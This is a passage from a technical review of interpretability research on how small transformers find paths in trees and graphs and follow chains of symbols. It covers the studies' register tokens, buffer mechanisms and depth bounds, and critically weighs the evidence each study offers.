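In one of several experiments on the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the network's last layers with a linear map trained to predict the next token from the vector at the point of the cut, a method similar to the tuned lens. By moving the cut, they obtained the best available guess after each layer, and they drew these guesses onto four trees with paths of 5, 8, 10 and 13 edges. They present the drawings as additional evidence for backward chaining, a term from older, symbolic AI for reasoning from a goal back to the starting point. However, four trees is a small sample, and a map trained to guess the answer can use any clue in the vector, including clues unrelated to the climb.

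Causal scrubbing gives much better evidence. If the head in layer *ℓ* only tells the final position which node is *ℓ* − 1 edges above the goal, then its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. Take layer 2 and the small tree above, where the goal's parent is 3. A second tree could have these edges:

3→1, 5→3, 2→4, 2→5; goal 1; root 2

The goal's parent is again 3, but the goal, the root and the correct first step (5 instead of 2) are different. If the head's output in the original tree is replaced with its output from the second tree, the network should still choose 2. If the output also carried the second tree's goal or first step in a form that later layers use, the prediction would probably get worse.

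Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps for each of the six heads and sorted the results by path length. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance, well above the 81% that a network could score by narrowing the first step to the root's two children and guessing. The result is therefore some evidence about how the network picks the right branch.

However, a head would also score highly if its output did not matter. On a path of two edges, for instance, the network can finish its climb by layer 3, so swapping the output of layer 6 might be harmless whatever it contains. A useful control would be to swap outputs between trees with different nodes at the relevant height. Performance should then collapse if the head does what the hypothesis claims. Brinkmann and colleagues do not report this control for the individual heads. The case for deduction heads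 therefore depends on the scrubbing results together with the weights of layer 2 and the attention patterns, which show the heads reading the expected edges in the expected order.

The analysis also covers only edge lists in backward order, which start with the leaves and go up level by level to the root. The network trained on shuffled lists, and random shuffling rarely produces this order, so the 99.7% accuracy comes almost entirely from inputs that the analysis does not directly cover.

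The order of the edges matters because a position can attend only to what comes before it. In a backward list, each edge comes before the edge above it, so an edge's position cannot attend to that edge's ancestors, which is sometimes possible in other orders. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a tree that contains the edges 8→7, 7→14 and 14→10. The position of the 10 attended first to the edge into 14 and, one layer later, to the edge into 7. The model was apparently climbing the tree from this position as well as from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues report preliminary observations that the network uses similar mechanisms for other orders, with minor variations.

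Even on backward lists, the hypothesis fails for part of the network once paths exceed five edges. The first four layers still pass most of the scrubbing test, so they seem to climb from the goal however far away the root is. But when Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the outputs of the heads in layers 5 and 6, the network became confidently wrong. Such errors can push the scrubbing score below zero because they give a higher loss than assigning all 35 tokens the same probability. For example, if the intact network has a loss of 0.02 and the altered one gives the correct node a probability of only 0.1%, the score is about −95%.

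On long paths, the outputs of the last two heads must therefore contain something besides the nodes four and five edges above the goal. The network solves nearly all trees, including many whose root is more than five edges above the goal. It is helped by stretches of path stored at spare token positions and a fallback heuristic for choosing between children.

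## Path-finding beyond the network's depth: subpaths stored at spare tokens

A climb of one edge per layer runs out of layers on long paths. Brinkmann and colleagues published the network's attention patterns for the following tree, whose path is far too long for the climb alone:

10→11, 12→10, 6→12, 3→2, 0→6, 4→3, 15→0, 14→4, 13→15, 8→14, 5→13, 7→8, 1→5, 9→7, 9→1; goal 11; root 9

Only the root has two children, so the tree consists of two long branches:

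9, 1, 5, 13, 15, 0, 6, 12, 10, 11

9, 7, 8, 14, 4, 3, 2

The goal is nine edges below the root. The climb at the final position adds nodes 10, 12, 6, 0 and 15 in layers 2 to 6 and ends four edges short of the root. The network therefore has to compute the upper part of the path elsewhere and move it to the final position by the end of the last layer.

### Register tokens

The attention head in each layer runs at every position, including many whose tokens hold no information the network still needs. The commas between edges never held any useful information, and a source token such as the 1 in 1→5 is useful only until layer 1 has copied it to the position of the 5. The network uses some of these spare positions as working memory, and Brinkmann and colleagues call them register tokens. Researchers have seen something similar in image models and in language models with filler tokens.

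A register goes through the same steps as the final position but starts from a different node, which Brinkmann and colleagues call its subgoal. In layer 1, the head copies the subgoal from the edge list into the register. From layer 2 onwards, it acts as a deduction head there too, adding the subgoal's parent, then its grandparent, and so on. With *s* for the subgoal and *p* for "parent of", a register holds this stretch of path after layer 4:

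*s*, *p*(*s*), *p*²(*s*), *p*³(*s*)

The registers in the edge list come before the goal, so their subgoals cannot depend on it. To see what determines them, Brinkmann and colleagues recorded the subgoals in 1,000 trees, counting a node as a register's subgoal if it met an attention threshold of 0.3. Each register mostly attended to the same node in every tree. Position 36, for example, usually attended to node 6.

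They found that the register starts from a node other than the preferred one in two cases. In the first, the preferred node does not appear before the register, so the causal mask hides it. In the second, the preferred node is a leaf, so it has no source token for the head to read.

The weights of layer 1 explain these preferences. Brinkmann and colleagues calculated

*R* = *W*ₚ *W*_QK *W*_Eᵀ

where *W*_E contains one vector per token, and *W*ₚ and *W*_QK are the position and query-key tables from the earlier analysis of layer 1. Each entry of *R* is the part of the attention score that depends only on the register's position and on the token it might read. They looked at seven register positions and found that each one's query matched particular source tokens, whatever the rest of the tree looked like.

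A register with a fixed subgoal, such as node 6, in effect starts from a random place in each tree, because the node numbers are random labels. Node 6 may be just above the goal in one tree and on the wrong branch in the next. Registers with different preferences therefore cover different parts of the tree. Some of this work is useless. In the tree above, a register that started from 4 would store 4, 14, 8 and 7, which all lie on the wrong branch.

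### Subpath merging

The network still has to connect the stored subpaths to the path at the final position, a step called subpath merging. In a schematic example from Brinkmann and colleagues, the final position holds the path up from the goal G through C to B, and a register holds the path up from B through E to A. Both paths contain B, so a single layer can copy the register's nodes to the final position and extend its path from B to A.

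The table below illustrates the idea with the nine-edge path, though the network may have used other subgoals in this tree. One of the two registers is at position 36, which is the 1 in 1→5 if we count from zero, as Brinkmann and colleagues do when they give the goal's position. Its usual subgoal, 6, is available here because 6 appears earlier in the list and is not a leaf. The other register is the separator after the last edge, and its subgoal, 15, is made up for this example.

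| Layer | Added at the final position | Added at the 1 in 1→5 | Added at the last separator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 (the goal) | 6 (subgoal) | 15 (subgoal) |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 15, 13 (from the 1 in 1→5) | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 5, 1, 9 (from the last separator) | not needed | not needed |

After layer 4, the path at the final position reaches node 6, where the register at position 36 started. Layer 5 copies that register's nodes and extends the path to 13. The register at the last separator also contains 13 and the nodes above it, so layer 6 can complete the path to the root. The network outputs 1, the node just below the root.

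The number of edges a merge adds depends on the subgoal. If the register at position 36 had started from 12, it would have held 12, 6, 0 and 15 after layer 4, and the merge would have added two edges instead of three. With ideal subgoals, this scheme covers ten edges: three from the climb up to layer 4, three from the merge in layer 5 and four from the merge in layer 6. It could cover more if registers also merged with one another. The longest possible path in a 16-node tree has 15 edges.

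A transformer could in principle extend its reach much faster. Maltoni and Ferrara point out that if every layer doubled the length of the known connections, six layers would be more than enough for 15 edges, since four doublings already give 16. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct a transformer that achieves such doubling. With *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, it can check before each move whether the target is within

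1 + 2^(*k*−3)

edges of the current node. This gives nine edges for six layers and 17 for seven. However, their construction merges sets of reachable nodes rather than stretches of path, and it lets positions read later parts of the input, which the tree network cannot do. It therefore shows what depth makes possible, not what the tree network learned.

How the tree network carries out a merge is unclear. The head in layer 5 would have to find a register that contains the right node among several others, and the network would have to track which of the copied nodes is highest in the tree. Brinkmann and colleagues do not identify the weights that do this, and Maltoni and Ferrara list the mechanism as an open question.

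### Evidence that the registers hold subpaths

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the stored subpath from a register's vector after layer 4. They represented each subpath as a 16-by-16 table, with a 1 for every edge in the subpath and a 0 everywhere else. After training on 8,000 examples, the probe reached an F1 score of 92.82% on 8,000 test examples. A probe that always answered 0 would have an F1 score of 0, even though it would get nearly every entry right.

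The researchers took the labels for this probe from the network's own attention patterns. At each layer, a register put nearly all its attention on one position, so they treated the nodes it attended to as the expected subpath. The probe's score shows that the head copied these nodes and that the register still held them after layer 4, which attention weights alone could not show. But if a register had attended to the wrong edge, the label would have contained the same error and the probe could still have matched it, so the 92.82% does not measure how often the registers store a correct piece of the tree. To measure that, the researchers could have taken only the subgoal from the attention pattern and worked out its ancestors from the tree.

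A patching experiment gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether the network uses what the registers hold. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the vectors at the register positions after layer 4 with vectors from a different tree and measured the effect on the logit difference at forks, where the network has to choose between children. They did ten runs of 1,000 samples each. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five edges, and a large effect beyond five. This fits the proposed mechanism well, since the climb at the final position can handle about five edges without the registers.

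The patch replaces everything at the register positions, so it doesn't show that the subpaths are what matters. It also inserts misleading information as well as removing the correct information. All trees use the same 16 numbers, so a register from another tree might hold a subpath, such as 6, 3, 8, 7, that is wrong for the current tree.

This could allow a more specific test. In the nine-edge example, inserting 6, 3, 8, 7 at the register that normally climbs from 6 should make the network choose 7 instead of 1. If it did so reliably, that would leave little doubt that it merges subpaths. Brinkmann and colleagues do not report such a test, and they conclude from their results that the subpaths are not the only influence on predictions for long paths.

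They also used attention knockout on individual trees. They stopped the final position from reading the registers in both of the last two layers, because if they had blocked only one, it could still have read the same information in the other. They used this to identify which registers mattered in a given tree, and they show those registers in their published attention patterns. They give no totals across many trees, so the knockout results are little evidence of how often the network depends on registers.

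### A fallback for choosing between children

Registers sometimes lack the part of the path that the network needs. For these cases, the network has a simple heuristic that Brinkmann and colleagues call one-step lookahead. It favours children of the current node that have children of their own, since a child without any is a dead end unless it is the goal.

The heads in layers 5 and 6 implement the heuristic. At the final position, they attend to the target position of every edge except the edges that leave the current node. By combining the heads' weights with the readout table, Brinkmann and colleagues found three effects on the logits:

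- Each edge lowers the logit of its target.
- Each edge raises the logit of its source.
- Each node on the path so far lowers its own logit.

The heads skip the edges that lead into the current node's children, so these children receive no penalty for being targets. They still receive the bonus for being sources if they have children of their own. The table shows the totals for nodes not yet on the path, assuming for simplicity that every effect has a size of 1.

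| Node | As a source | As a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of the current node, with one child | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Child of the current node, leaf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Node elsewhere, with one child | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Leaf elsewhere | 0 | −1 | −1 |

By the same count, a node elsewhere in the tree with two children would get +1 (two bonuses and one penalty), the same as the child the network should choose. Brinkmann and colleagues say that the effects on other nodes roughly cancel. For nodes with two children, that can only happen if the effects differ in size or some additional mechanism is involved.

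The heuristic does not help with the nine-edge example, where both 1 and 7 have a child. It works best when the path is very long, because few nodes are left for side branches. For example, a path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes. If the other two are single leaves attached at different places, the heuristic picks the correct child at both forks. The network can do well on very long paths without computing how the current node connects to the goal, so its accuracy on them is not good evidence of deep search.

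Linear probes at the final position support this account. A probe for the current node's children had an F1 score of 0 after layer 4, 47.88% after layer 5 and 98.20% after layer 6. The score of a probe for whether these children are leaves rose from 49.71% after layer 5 to 95.76% after layer 6. The information thus appears in the layers whose heads implement the heuristic. However, the vector after layer 6 also contains the network's prediction, and at a node with only one child, the correct prediction is that child. Any network that solves the task would therefore be expected to show part of this high score for children after layer 6. The analysis of the weights is better evidence for the heuristic, although Brinkmann and colleagues illustrate the resulting logits with a single example.

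### Scrubbing with registers and targets left intact

In the original scrubbing test, swapping the outputs of the heads in layers 5 and 6 between trees made the network confidently wrong on long paths. Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the test, but in these two layers they left what the heads read from target positions and registers unchanged and swapped only the contributions from other positions. The network then kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths.

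The comparison suggests that the information the original hypothesis left out comes from the target positions and the registers. It is weaker evidence than the original test because it does not check what that information is. Together, the target positions hold every edge in the tree, so leaving them intact preserves most of what the last two heads could need under almost any hypothesis. The network would presumably also have passed if its registers stored something other than subpaths. A stricter test would have swapped a register's contribution between two trees in which it should hold the same subpath, as the original test did for the nodes above the goal.

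### Later work on the same task

Maltoni and Ferrara re-examined the published code and data and found two problems. The first is that Brinkmann and colleagues describe the network's 99.7% accuracy as the share of trees for which it got the whole path right, but their code calculates the share of correct tokens. The difference matters most for long paths. A nine-edge path takes nine correct predictions in a row, and if each were right 99.7% of the time, independently of the others, the whole path would be right about 97.3% of the time. In practice, errors are probably concentrated at forks far from the goal, so the easy predictions near the goal raise the average and hide some of the failures on paths that depend on registers.

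The generated trees were also biased. The program built the path to the goal first and then attached the other nodes in numerical order. An edge that started off that path therefore always led to a higher-numbered node, so any edge to a lower-numbered node had to start on the correct path. A network can use this clue without following the edges. Maltoni and Ferrara also tried a variant of the task in which the network only had to answer whether the goal was reachable from the root. Accuracy was 80–90% on the biased trees and fell to 50–60%, close to guessing, when they removed the bias.

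The bias probably does not explain the register results. The nine-edge example breaks the pattern, because 4 is a child of 14 on the wrong branch, so the clue would favour 7 over 1 at the root. After fixing both problems, Maltoni and Ferrara trained a new network with the same number of layers and heads, which got 99.9% of complete paths right. They also dropped the separate tokens for source and target nodes, which turned out to be unnecessary.

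They write that their experiments confirmed the original findings, but they publish no probing or patching results for registers, and their account of merging relies on the original evidence. Their work mainly confirms that a network of this size can learn the task from unbiased trees. No published study seems to have repeated the register experiments on a second network.

Other recent work is only loosely related. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on several graph tasks and traced their computations with transcoders, which are more interpretable replacements for the MLPs. It reports that merging information from different tokens is central to all the tasks, including path-finding. But its main path-finding example has only two edges, so a network could solve it without storing subpaths. The proofs by Yang and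 colleagues concern a transformer that writes out every step and therefore doesn't need registers.

### Other edge orders and larger networks

The evidence for registers comes from edge lists in backward order, where the target positions can't climb. Only positions near the end of the list can attend to enough edges to climb far, and the registers that Brinkmann and colleagues point out in their examples are all at position 36 or later.

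If the list runs from the root down to the leaves, every target position can attend to all the edges above its node. The researchers report that the network then seems to use all 15 target positions as registers, each climbing from its own node. The final position would no longer depend on a few fixed subgoals, because it could find a stored subpath for any node it reached. This differs considerably from the backward case, even if the individual lookups are the same. The shuffled lists in the training data are an intermediate case where only some target positions can climb, and nobody has worked out in detail how the network handles them.

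The researchers also suspect that having only one attention head per layer forced the network to learn a mechanism that is easier to interpret. They trained networks with six layers and four heads per layer to find paths in general directed graphs, where a node can have several incoming edges, so a lookup no longer returns a single parent. These networks learned the task but had too many interacting components for the researchers to work out the mechanism by hand.

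## Following a chain of symbols: separate subspaces and the limits set by depth

After a merge, the final position of the tree network can hold ten nodes at once, and it is unclear how the network keeps them apart. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, studied this problem on a simpler task without forks. The input is a list of pairs in any order, followed by a start symbol:

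b→c, e→f, a→b, c→d; start a

The network receives the sequence b c e f a b c d a, without arrows, and has to output the symbol it reaches after a fixed number of steps. For two steps from a, the answer is c. Each step is a lookup like a deduction head's, except that it goes from the first symbol of a pair to the second.

### A separate matrix for every layer

An attention head multiplies everything it copies by its value table and then by its output table. Together, these two amount to a single matrix, *W*₁ for layer 1, *W*₂ for layer 2 and so on. A symbol that layer 2 copies therefore ends up in a different form from the same symbol copied by layer 1, and both differ from the symbol's original token vector. With vectors written as rows, a three-layer network can follow the chain from a to c like this:

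1. In layer 1, the second position of each pair copies the first symbol. The b in a→b then holds b + a*W*₁, and the c in b→c holds c + b*W*₁.
2. In layer 2, the final position, which holds a, attends to the position with a*W*₁ and copies its contents. It now holds a + b*W*₂ + a*W*₁*W*₂.
3. In layer 3, the final position attends to the position with b*W*₁ and copies c from there, in the form c*W*₃. The readout table is set up to read this form, so the network outputs c.

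Wang and colleagues call each of these forms a buffer. If the matrices are random and the vectors are long, multiplying by the transpose of *W*₂ recovers b and turns everything else at the position into weak noise. The buffers therefore behave like separate subspaces, even though all the items are summed in one vector.

The network also has to recognise that b*W*₂ at the final position and b*W*₁ in the list are the same symbol. Wang and colleagues call this same-token matching. Let *M*₃ be the matrix that combines layer 3's query and key tables. The attention score between the two copies is

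(b*W*₂) *M*₃ (b*W*₁)ᵀ = b (*W*₂ *M*₃ *W*₁ᵀ) bᵀ

If the product in brackets is close to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the score is simply b multiplied by itself, or about 1. Two different symbols would score close to 0. The general condition for layer *ℓ*, from layer 3 onwards, is

*W*₍*ℓ*₋₁₎ *M*₍*ℓ*₎ *W*₁ᵀ ≈ *I*

Layer 2 needs only *M*₂*W*₁ᵀ ≈ *I*, because the start symbol is still in its original form. This condition does not depend on any particular symbol, so a network that meets it can match symbols that were not in its training data.

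The other items at a position add error to the score. Wang and colleagues show that this error is on the order of *n*/√*d* for *n* items in a vector with *d* entries. Three items in a vector with 400 entries give an error of about 0.15, which is small compared with a true match's score of 1. Shorter vectors or longer chains would make mistakes more likely.

### Evidence from a trained network

In the October 2024 revision of the study, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer network with one head per layer on 200,000 two-step chains. Each 13-token input contained six pairs and the start symbol. The network reached 100% accuracy on a test set that contained no pairs from training. In a harder test, they used an untrained token as the intermediate symbol (the b between a and c), and accuracy stayed above 82%. Memorised associations between symbols could not explain this, since the network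 had learned nothing about the new token.

Wang and colleagues then examined the weights using two scores. The matching score is the average share of attention a symbol would give to its own copy when other symbols are also present. The kernel score measures how much the diagonal entries of the product above stand out, since an identity matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Both scores rose during training along with accuracy, on familiar and new tokens.

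The product cannot be very close to the identity in this network, because the queries and keys have only 64 entries and the product therefore preserves at most 64 independent directions out of 400. Matching can still work, because the right symbol only has to score higher than the others in the list. The scores also leave out the effect of the MLPs. When Wang and colleagues included it, the diagonal entries were still the largest in most cases.

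All of this evidence is correlational, since the scores measure what the weights could do and nobody intervened on the trained network. A causal test would be easy to design, because the hypothesis specifies where the intermediate result is, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. After layer 2, a researcher could subtract b*W*₂ from the final position and add e*W*₂. If layer 3 uses this buffer, the network should output f, the successor of e, instead of c.

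They built a network by hand. They set each query table from layer 3 onwards to the transpose of the previous layer's writing matrix, and each key table from layer 2 onwards to the transpose of *W*₁. The query table of layer 2 was the identity matrix, since the start symbol is still in its original form there. They used random writing matrices and switched off the MLPs. With eight layers and no training, the network followed a chain for seven steps. It answered correctly with the pairs in natural, reverse and random order, and also with irrelevant tokens inserted. This shows that the mechanism works on its own, but the conditions were generous. The vectors had 10,000 entries, 25 times as many as in the trained network.

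Their remaining experiment is causal, but it intervenes on training rather than on a finished network. They added a fixed random matrix to each layer's writing matrix and to its query-key matrix, with a learned weight for each addition. In effect, this gives the network an extra buffer from the start. A three-layer network with only 30,000 training examples failed to learn the two-step task, but it generalised much better with the random matrices. The improvement depended on the starting values of these weights, appearing when the two had the same sign or when the query-key weight started at zero. One would expect some dependence on sign if the two additions have to work together.

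Adding identity matrices instead did not help, although it had helped with one-step tasks in earlier research. Wang and colleagues attribute this to interference. With an identity matrix, a second copy of a lands in the same directions as b, so the position holds a*W*₁ + (*β*a + b), where *β* is the learned weight, and the network can no longer read b cleanly. The comparison shows that not just any added matrix will help, but random matrices might still help for some reason other than buffers, such as a better starting point for training.

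Wang and colleagues also tried both methods on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. They trained it on 500,000 true-or-false questions from PrOntoQA, a dataset of short, three-step logical arguments. With random matrices, the model needed 75% fewer training iterations to generalise. This is a practical gain but weak evidence about how GPT-2 solves these questions, since Wang and colleagues did not look for buffers in it.

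### Joining pieces in parallel

A network with *L* layers can take *L* − 1 steps if it does one lookup in every layer after the first. Wang and colleagues also trained a four-layer network on four-step chains, which are one step too long for this method. The attention patterns suggest that the network did two lookups in the same layer. After its first lookup, it also matched stored position numbers instead of symbols, much like the alternative induction circuit in GPT-2.

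A network can go much further if every position extends its own piece of the chain at the same time. Take a chain with eight steps, with its pairs in order:

a→b, b→c, c→d, d→e, e→f, f→g, g→h, h→i; start a

Layer 1 works as before, so the second position of every pair holds both symbols. In layer 2, the c in b→c attends to the b in a→b and copies its contents, so it holds a, b and c, a two-step piece of the chain. The d in c→d likewise gets b, c and d, and so on down the list. In layer 3, each position joins its two-step piece to the one that ends where its own begins, which makes a four-step piece, and layer 4 joins those into eight-step pieces.

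| Layer | Longest piece at a position in the list | Last symbol at the final position | Steps from a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | a | 0 |
| 2 | 2 steps | b | 1 |
| 3 | 4 steps | d | 3 |
| 4 | 8 steps | h | 7 |
| 5 | not needed | i | 8 |

In each layer, the final position can add a piece of the chain equal in length to those the previous layer made available. It gains one step in layer 2, two in layer 3 and four in layer 4, for a total of seven. The eighth step, which reaches i, needs layer 5. That layer can add up to eight steps, so five layers are enough for 15 steps in principle. With one lookup per layer, reaching i would take nine layers.

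The pieces do not have to be in order for this to work. When two neighbouring pieces sit at different positions, the later position can read the earlier one and join them, whichever half of the chain it holds. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, use this to prove that *L* layers can always take at least

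2^(*L*−1) − 1

steps, provided that the vectors are long enough to hold all the symbols without interference. In their model, a position receives everything held by any earlier position with which it shares a symbol.

Some orders allow more, because a position can join a piece on either side of its own in the same layer. Consider four pairs with three layers:

b→c, d→e, c→d, a→b; start a

In layer 2, the position that holds c and d can read both b→c and d→e, since both come before it. It then holds b, c, d and e. The final position has meanwhile found b, and in layer 3 it copies the whole stretch and reaches e, four steps from a. If c→d came before b→c or d→e, the position could join only one of them in layer 2, and the final position would get no further than d. Repeating this threefold joining in every layer gives the upper bound

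(3^(*L*−1) − 1) / 2

Tian and colleagues describe a large class of orders that reach it and construct a transformer that does so. For three layers, the two bounds are 3 and 4.

Tian and colleagues also trained three-layer networks, again testing them on pairs that had not occurred in training. The networks solved every three-step chain, but only 46.1% of four-step chains and 25.1% of five-step chains. For four steps, the proof predicts success only if the chain's third pair comes after both the second and the fourth in the input. Accuracy was about 90% in those cases and about 20% in all others. If every order is equally likely, a third of the inputs meet this condition, which implies an overall accuracy of about 43%, close to the measured 46.1%.

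This dependence on order is good evidence that the trained network joins pieces of the chain at earlier positions. The final position can attend to the whole list, so the order of the pairs would make little difference if all the lookups happened there. The evidence is only behavioural, so it doesn't identify which heads are involved or how they keep the symbols separate.

### How far a given depth can reach

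Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, found the same doubling in a task they call *k*-hop induction. It repeats the operation of an induction head *k* times on an ordinary sequence of letters, such as

b a e b c a b e b d e a

The last letter is a. The previous a is in sixth place, followed by b, so one hop leads to that b. The previous b is in fourth place, followed by c, so the second hop leads to that c. Hops never lead to a later position, so the causal mask never blocks information required at a position. Once every position stores where one hop leads, the model can read the result stored at that destination to get where two hops lead. Repeating this step gives the result of four hops, then eight.

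Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with one head per layer can do *k* hops with

⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2

layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Six layers are enough for up to 31 hops, the same number as the lower bound of Tian and colleagues.

They then trained networks with two to six layers on sequences of 100 letters, with up to 16 hops. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops the networks could learn. Four-layer networks performed well on up to four hops, five-layer networks on up to eight, and six-layer networks on up to 16. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate results in the proof, so training probably found a similar algorithm, although this evidence is again correlational.

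Growth much faster than this is probably impossible. Sanford and colleagues show that many computers with little memory each can simulate a transformer by exchanging messages in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's depth. Computer scientists conjecture that such a group needs a number of rounds proportional to log *N* to distinguish one ring of *N* nodes from two rings of half the size. If the conjecture is true, a transformer of moderate width needs a depth at least proportional to log *k* for *k* hops. The threefold joining of Tian and colleagues is consistent with this limit, because changing the base of the logarithm from 2 to 3 reduces the depth only by a constant factor.

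Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, approach the question through circuit complexity, the study of what networks of logic gates can compute. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that gate networks of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input size and a gate can check whether enough of its inputs are 1. Under widely held conjectures, deciding whether a graph contains a path between two given vertices is outside this class, so no fixed number of layers would be enough for graphs of every size.

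This is a statement about inputs without any limit on length. It is compatible with a six-layer network that handles every tree with 16 nodes. For bounded inputs, Merrill and Sabharwal give a construction whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of vertices, *n*. Let *B*ₗ(*i*, *j*) mean that there is a path of at most 2ˡ edges from *i* to *j*. Then

*B*ₗ₊₁(*i*, *j*) is true if *B*ₗ(*i*, *k*) and *B*ₗ(*k*, *j*) are both true for some vertex *k*

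Each doubling takes two layers. The first checks all the possible midpoints *k* at extra padding tokens, of which the construction needs *n*³, and the second collects the results. The same two layers repeat with the same weights. Before the first doubling, the network spends 17 layers on preparation, mostly on working out which vertices each position stands for. With one more layer to read off the answer, the total is

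18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A network with 32 layers can handle 128 vertices, and one with 80 layers about 2.1 billion. With six layers the formula gives nothing at all.

The table compares the bounds at six layers, including the distance at which the graph search of Ma and Sojoudi can detect its target.

| Method | Formula for *L* layers | Steps with six layers | Main assumptions |
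|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup per layer | *L* − 1 | 5 | One position does all the lookups |
| Doubling (Tian and colleagues) | 2^(*L*−1) − 1 | 31 | A chain without forks, in any order |
| Doubling (Sanford and colleagues) | 2^(*L*−1) − 1 | 31 | Each hop leads back in the text |
| Threefold joining (Tian and colleagues) | (3^(*L*−1) − 1) / 2 | 121 | A chain without forks, in a favourable order |
| Reachable sets (Ma and Sojoudi) | 1 + 2^(*L*−3) | 9 | Any directed graph, no causal mask |

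The limit is much lower for graphs (9) than for chains (31), mainly because a graph can have forks and cycles. In a chain, each symbol has at most one successor, so a layer that finds the matching pair has found the next step. In a graph, the network must collect all the vertices that an edge leads to and then choose between them. Ma and Sojoudi use layer 1 to copy the ends of each edge together and layer 2 to gather neighbours. Only layers 3, 4 and 5 double the range, taking it from one edge to eight, and layer 6 selects the next vertex. The move from the current vertex to that one adds the ninth edge.

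None of these numbers is a limit for the tree network. It has forks and a causal mask, and its vectors have only 128 entries, which may be too few to hold the information that full doubling would produce. The backward edge lists are another obstacle. A position in a chain can extend its piece in either direction, but in a tree, extending downwards would mean following both branches at every fork.

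Training may also fall short of what is possible on paper. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track successive rearrangements of five items, a task in which every step changes the result. They measured the longest sequence on which a network was at least 95% accurate. For the best networks, the relation between the number of layers *d* and this length *n* was approximately

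*d* = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8

so it took nearly five extra layers to double the length. Width helped much less. With the depth fixed at six layers, doubling the width added only about seven tokens. Both results fit the theory, which predicts logarithmic growth in depth and exponential growth in width.

### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought removes the limit because each written step starts a new forward pass. Wang and colleagues explain that in a single pass, the network needs a new buffer for b, another for c and so on, and each later layer must learn to read the previous layer's buffer. If the network outputs b as a token, b appears in its original form at a new final position, where a was before, so the same layer can look it up with the same weights. Layer 1 combines the pairs and layer 2 finds the next symbol, so two layers are enough for a chain of any length. Wang and colleagues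 illustrate this with a diagram but do not test it on a trained network.

Writing out intermediate steps makes the computation longer. Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer needs at least *k* written tokens for *k* hops, unless it is extremely wide. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, although logarithmic growth in depth would be enough to find paths. So the eight-step chain takes eight forward passes with two layers each, or a single pass with five layers.

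Writing out steps also lets a network correct wrong turns. Ma and Sojoudi construct a two-layer transformer that performs depth-first search in a directed graph. The search follows edges to unvisited vertices until it reaches a dead end, then goes back to the previous vertex and tries another edge. The written path lists every vertex visited, so it serves as the network's memory.

Layer 1 copies each token into the position after it, as in an induction circuit. Layer 2 has two heads. One finds the edges that leave the current vertex and raises the scores of the vertices they lead to, while subtracting from the scores of those already in the written path. The other finds the vertex from which the search first reached the current one and gives it a lower score than the unvisited vertices. The network therefore goes back only when no edge from the current vertex leads to an unvisited one.

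The first layer is hard to do without. Ma and Sojoudi measure the size of an attention layer as the number of heads times the vector length times the number of bits per entry, which is roughly the amount of information the layer can deliver to one position. For graphs with *N* vertices and many edges, a single layer needs a size proportional to *N*², whereas two layers need only about *N* log *N* each. As with induction heads, this is because attention from the final position cannot pick out the current vertex's target while the two ends of each edge are still at separate positions. The final position would therefore have to receive information about all the targets at once. The one-layer transformer of Yang and colleagues avoids this problem because its input already combines the ends of each edge.

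### Proofs that training finds these methods

Training does not necessarily find a set of weights just because it exists, but there are now proofs that it can for path-finding with a written chain of thought. The solution that Yang and colleagues derive for trees also works on trees outside the training data. Their proof covers the two-stage task, in which the heads learn to divide the work without explicit supervision.

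Ma and Sojoudi prove a similar result for depth-first search. They trained on one small graph with every relabelling of its vertices and analysed training as a continuous process, as if gradient descent took infinitely small steps. The error then shrinks towards zero on every directed graph with the same number of vertices, including graphs with cycles. In experiments with 16 vertices, the predicted rates closely matched those measured on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs.

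The proof applies only under narrow conditions. Layer 1 is fixed, and training changes only layer 2's query-key matrices, which determine what the heads attend to. The starting values are also chosen carefully, because if they were all equal, the head for going back might never become active. Ma and Sojoudi say the next step is to train the whole network on a wider range of graphs.

Both proofs concern networks that write out every step. Sanford and colleagues had only experiments on doubling within a single forward pass, and they did not explain why training finds such a solution.

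## Searching a directed graph from every vertex at once

Brinkmann and colleagues could not work out by hand how their networks find paths in general directed graphs. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) automated the analysis and found signs of doubling in networks that search graphs with many forks.

### The task and its difficulty

Their graphs are acyclic, meaning that the arrows never lead back to an earlier vertex. The input lists the edges in random order, followed by a start and a goal:

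4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4, 2→3; start 8; goal 6

The network has to output the next vertex on a path to the goal, which is 3. The other branch runs from 8 through 4 and ends at 1.

Saparov and colleagues measure the difficulty of a graph by its lookahead:

*L* = min(|*P*|, maxᵢ |*S*ᵢ|)

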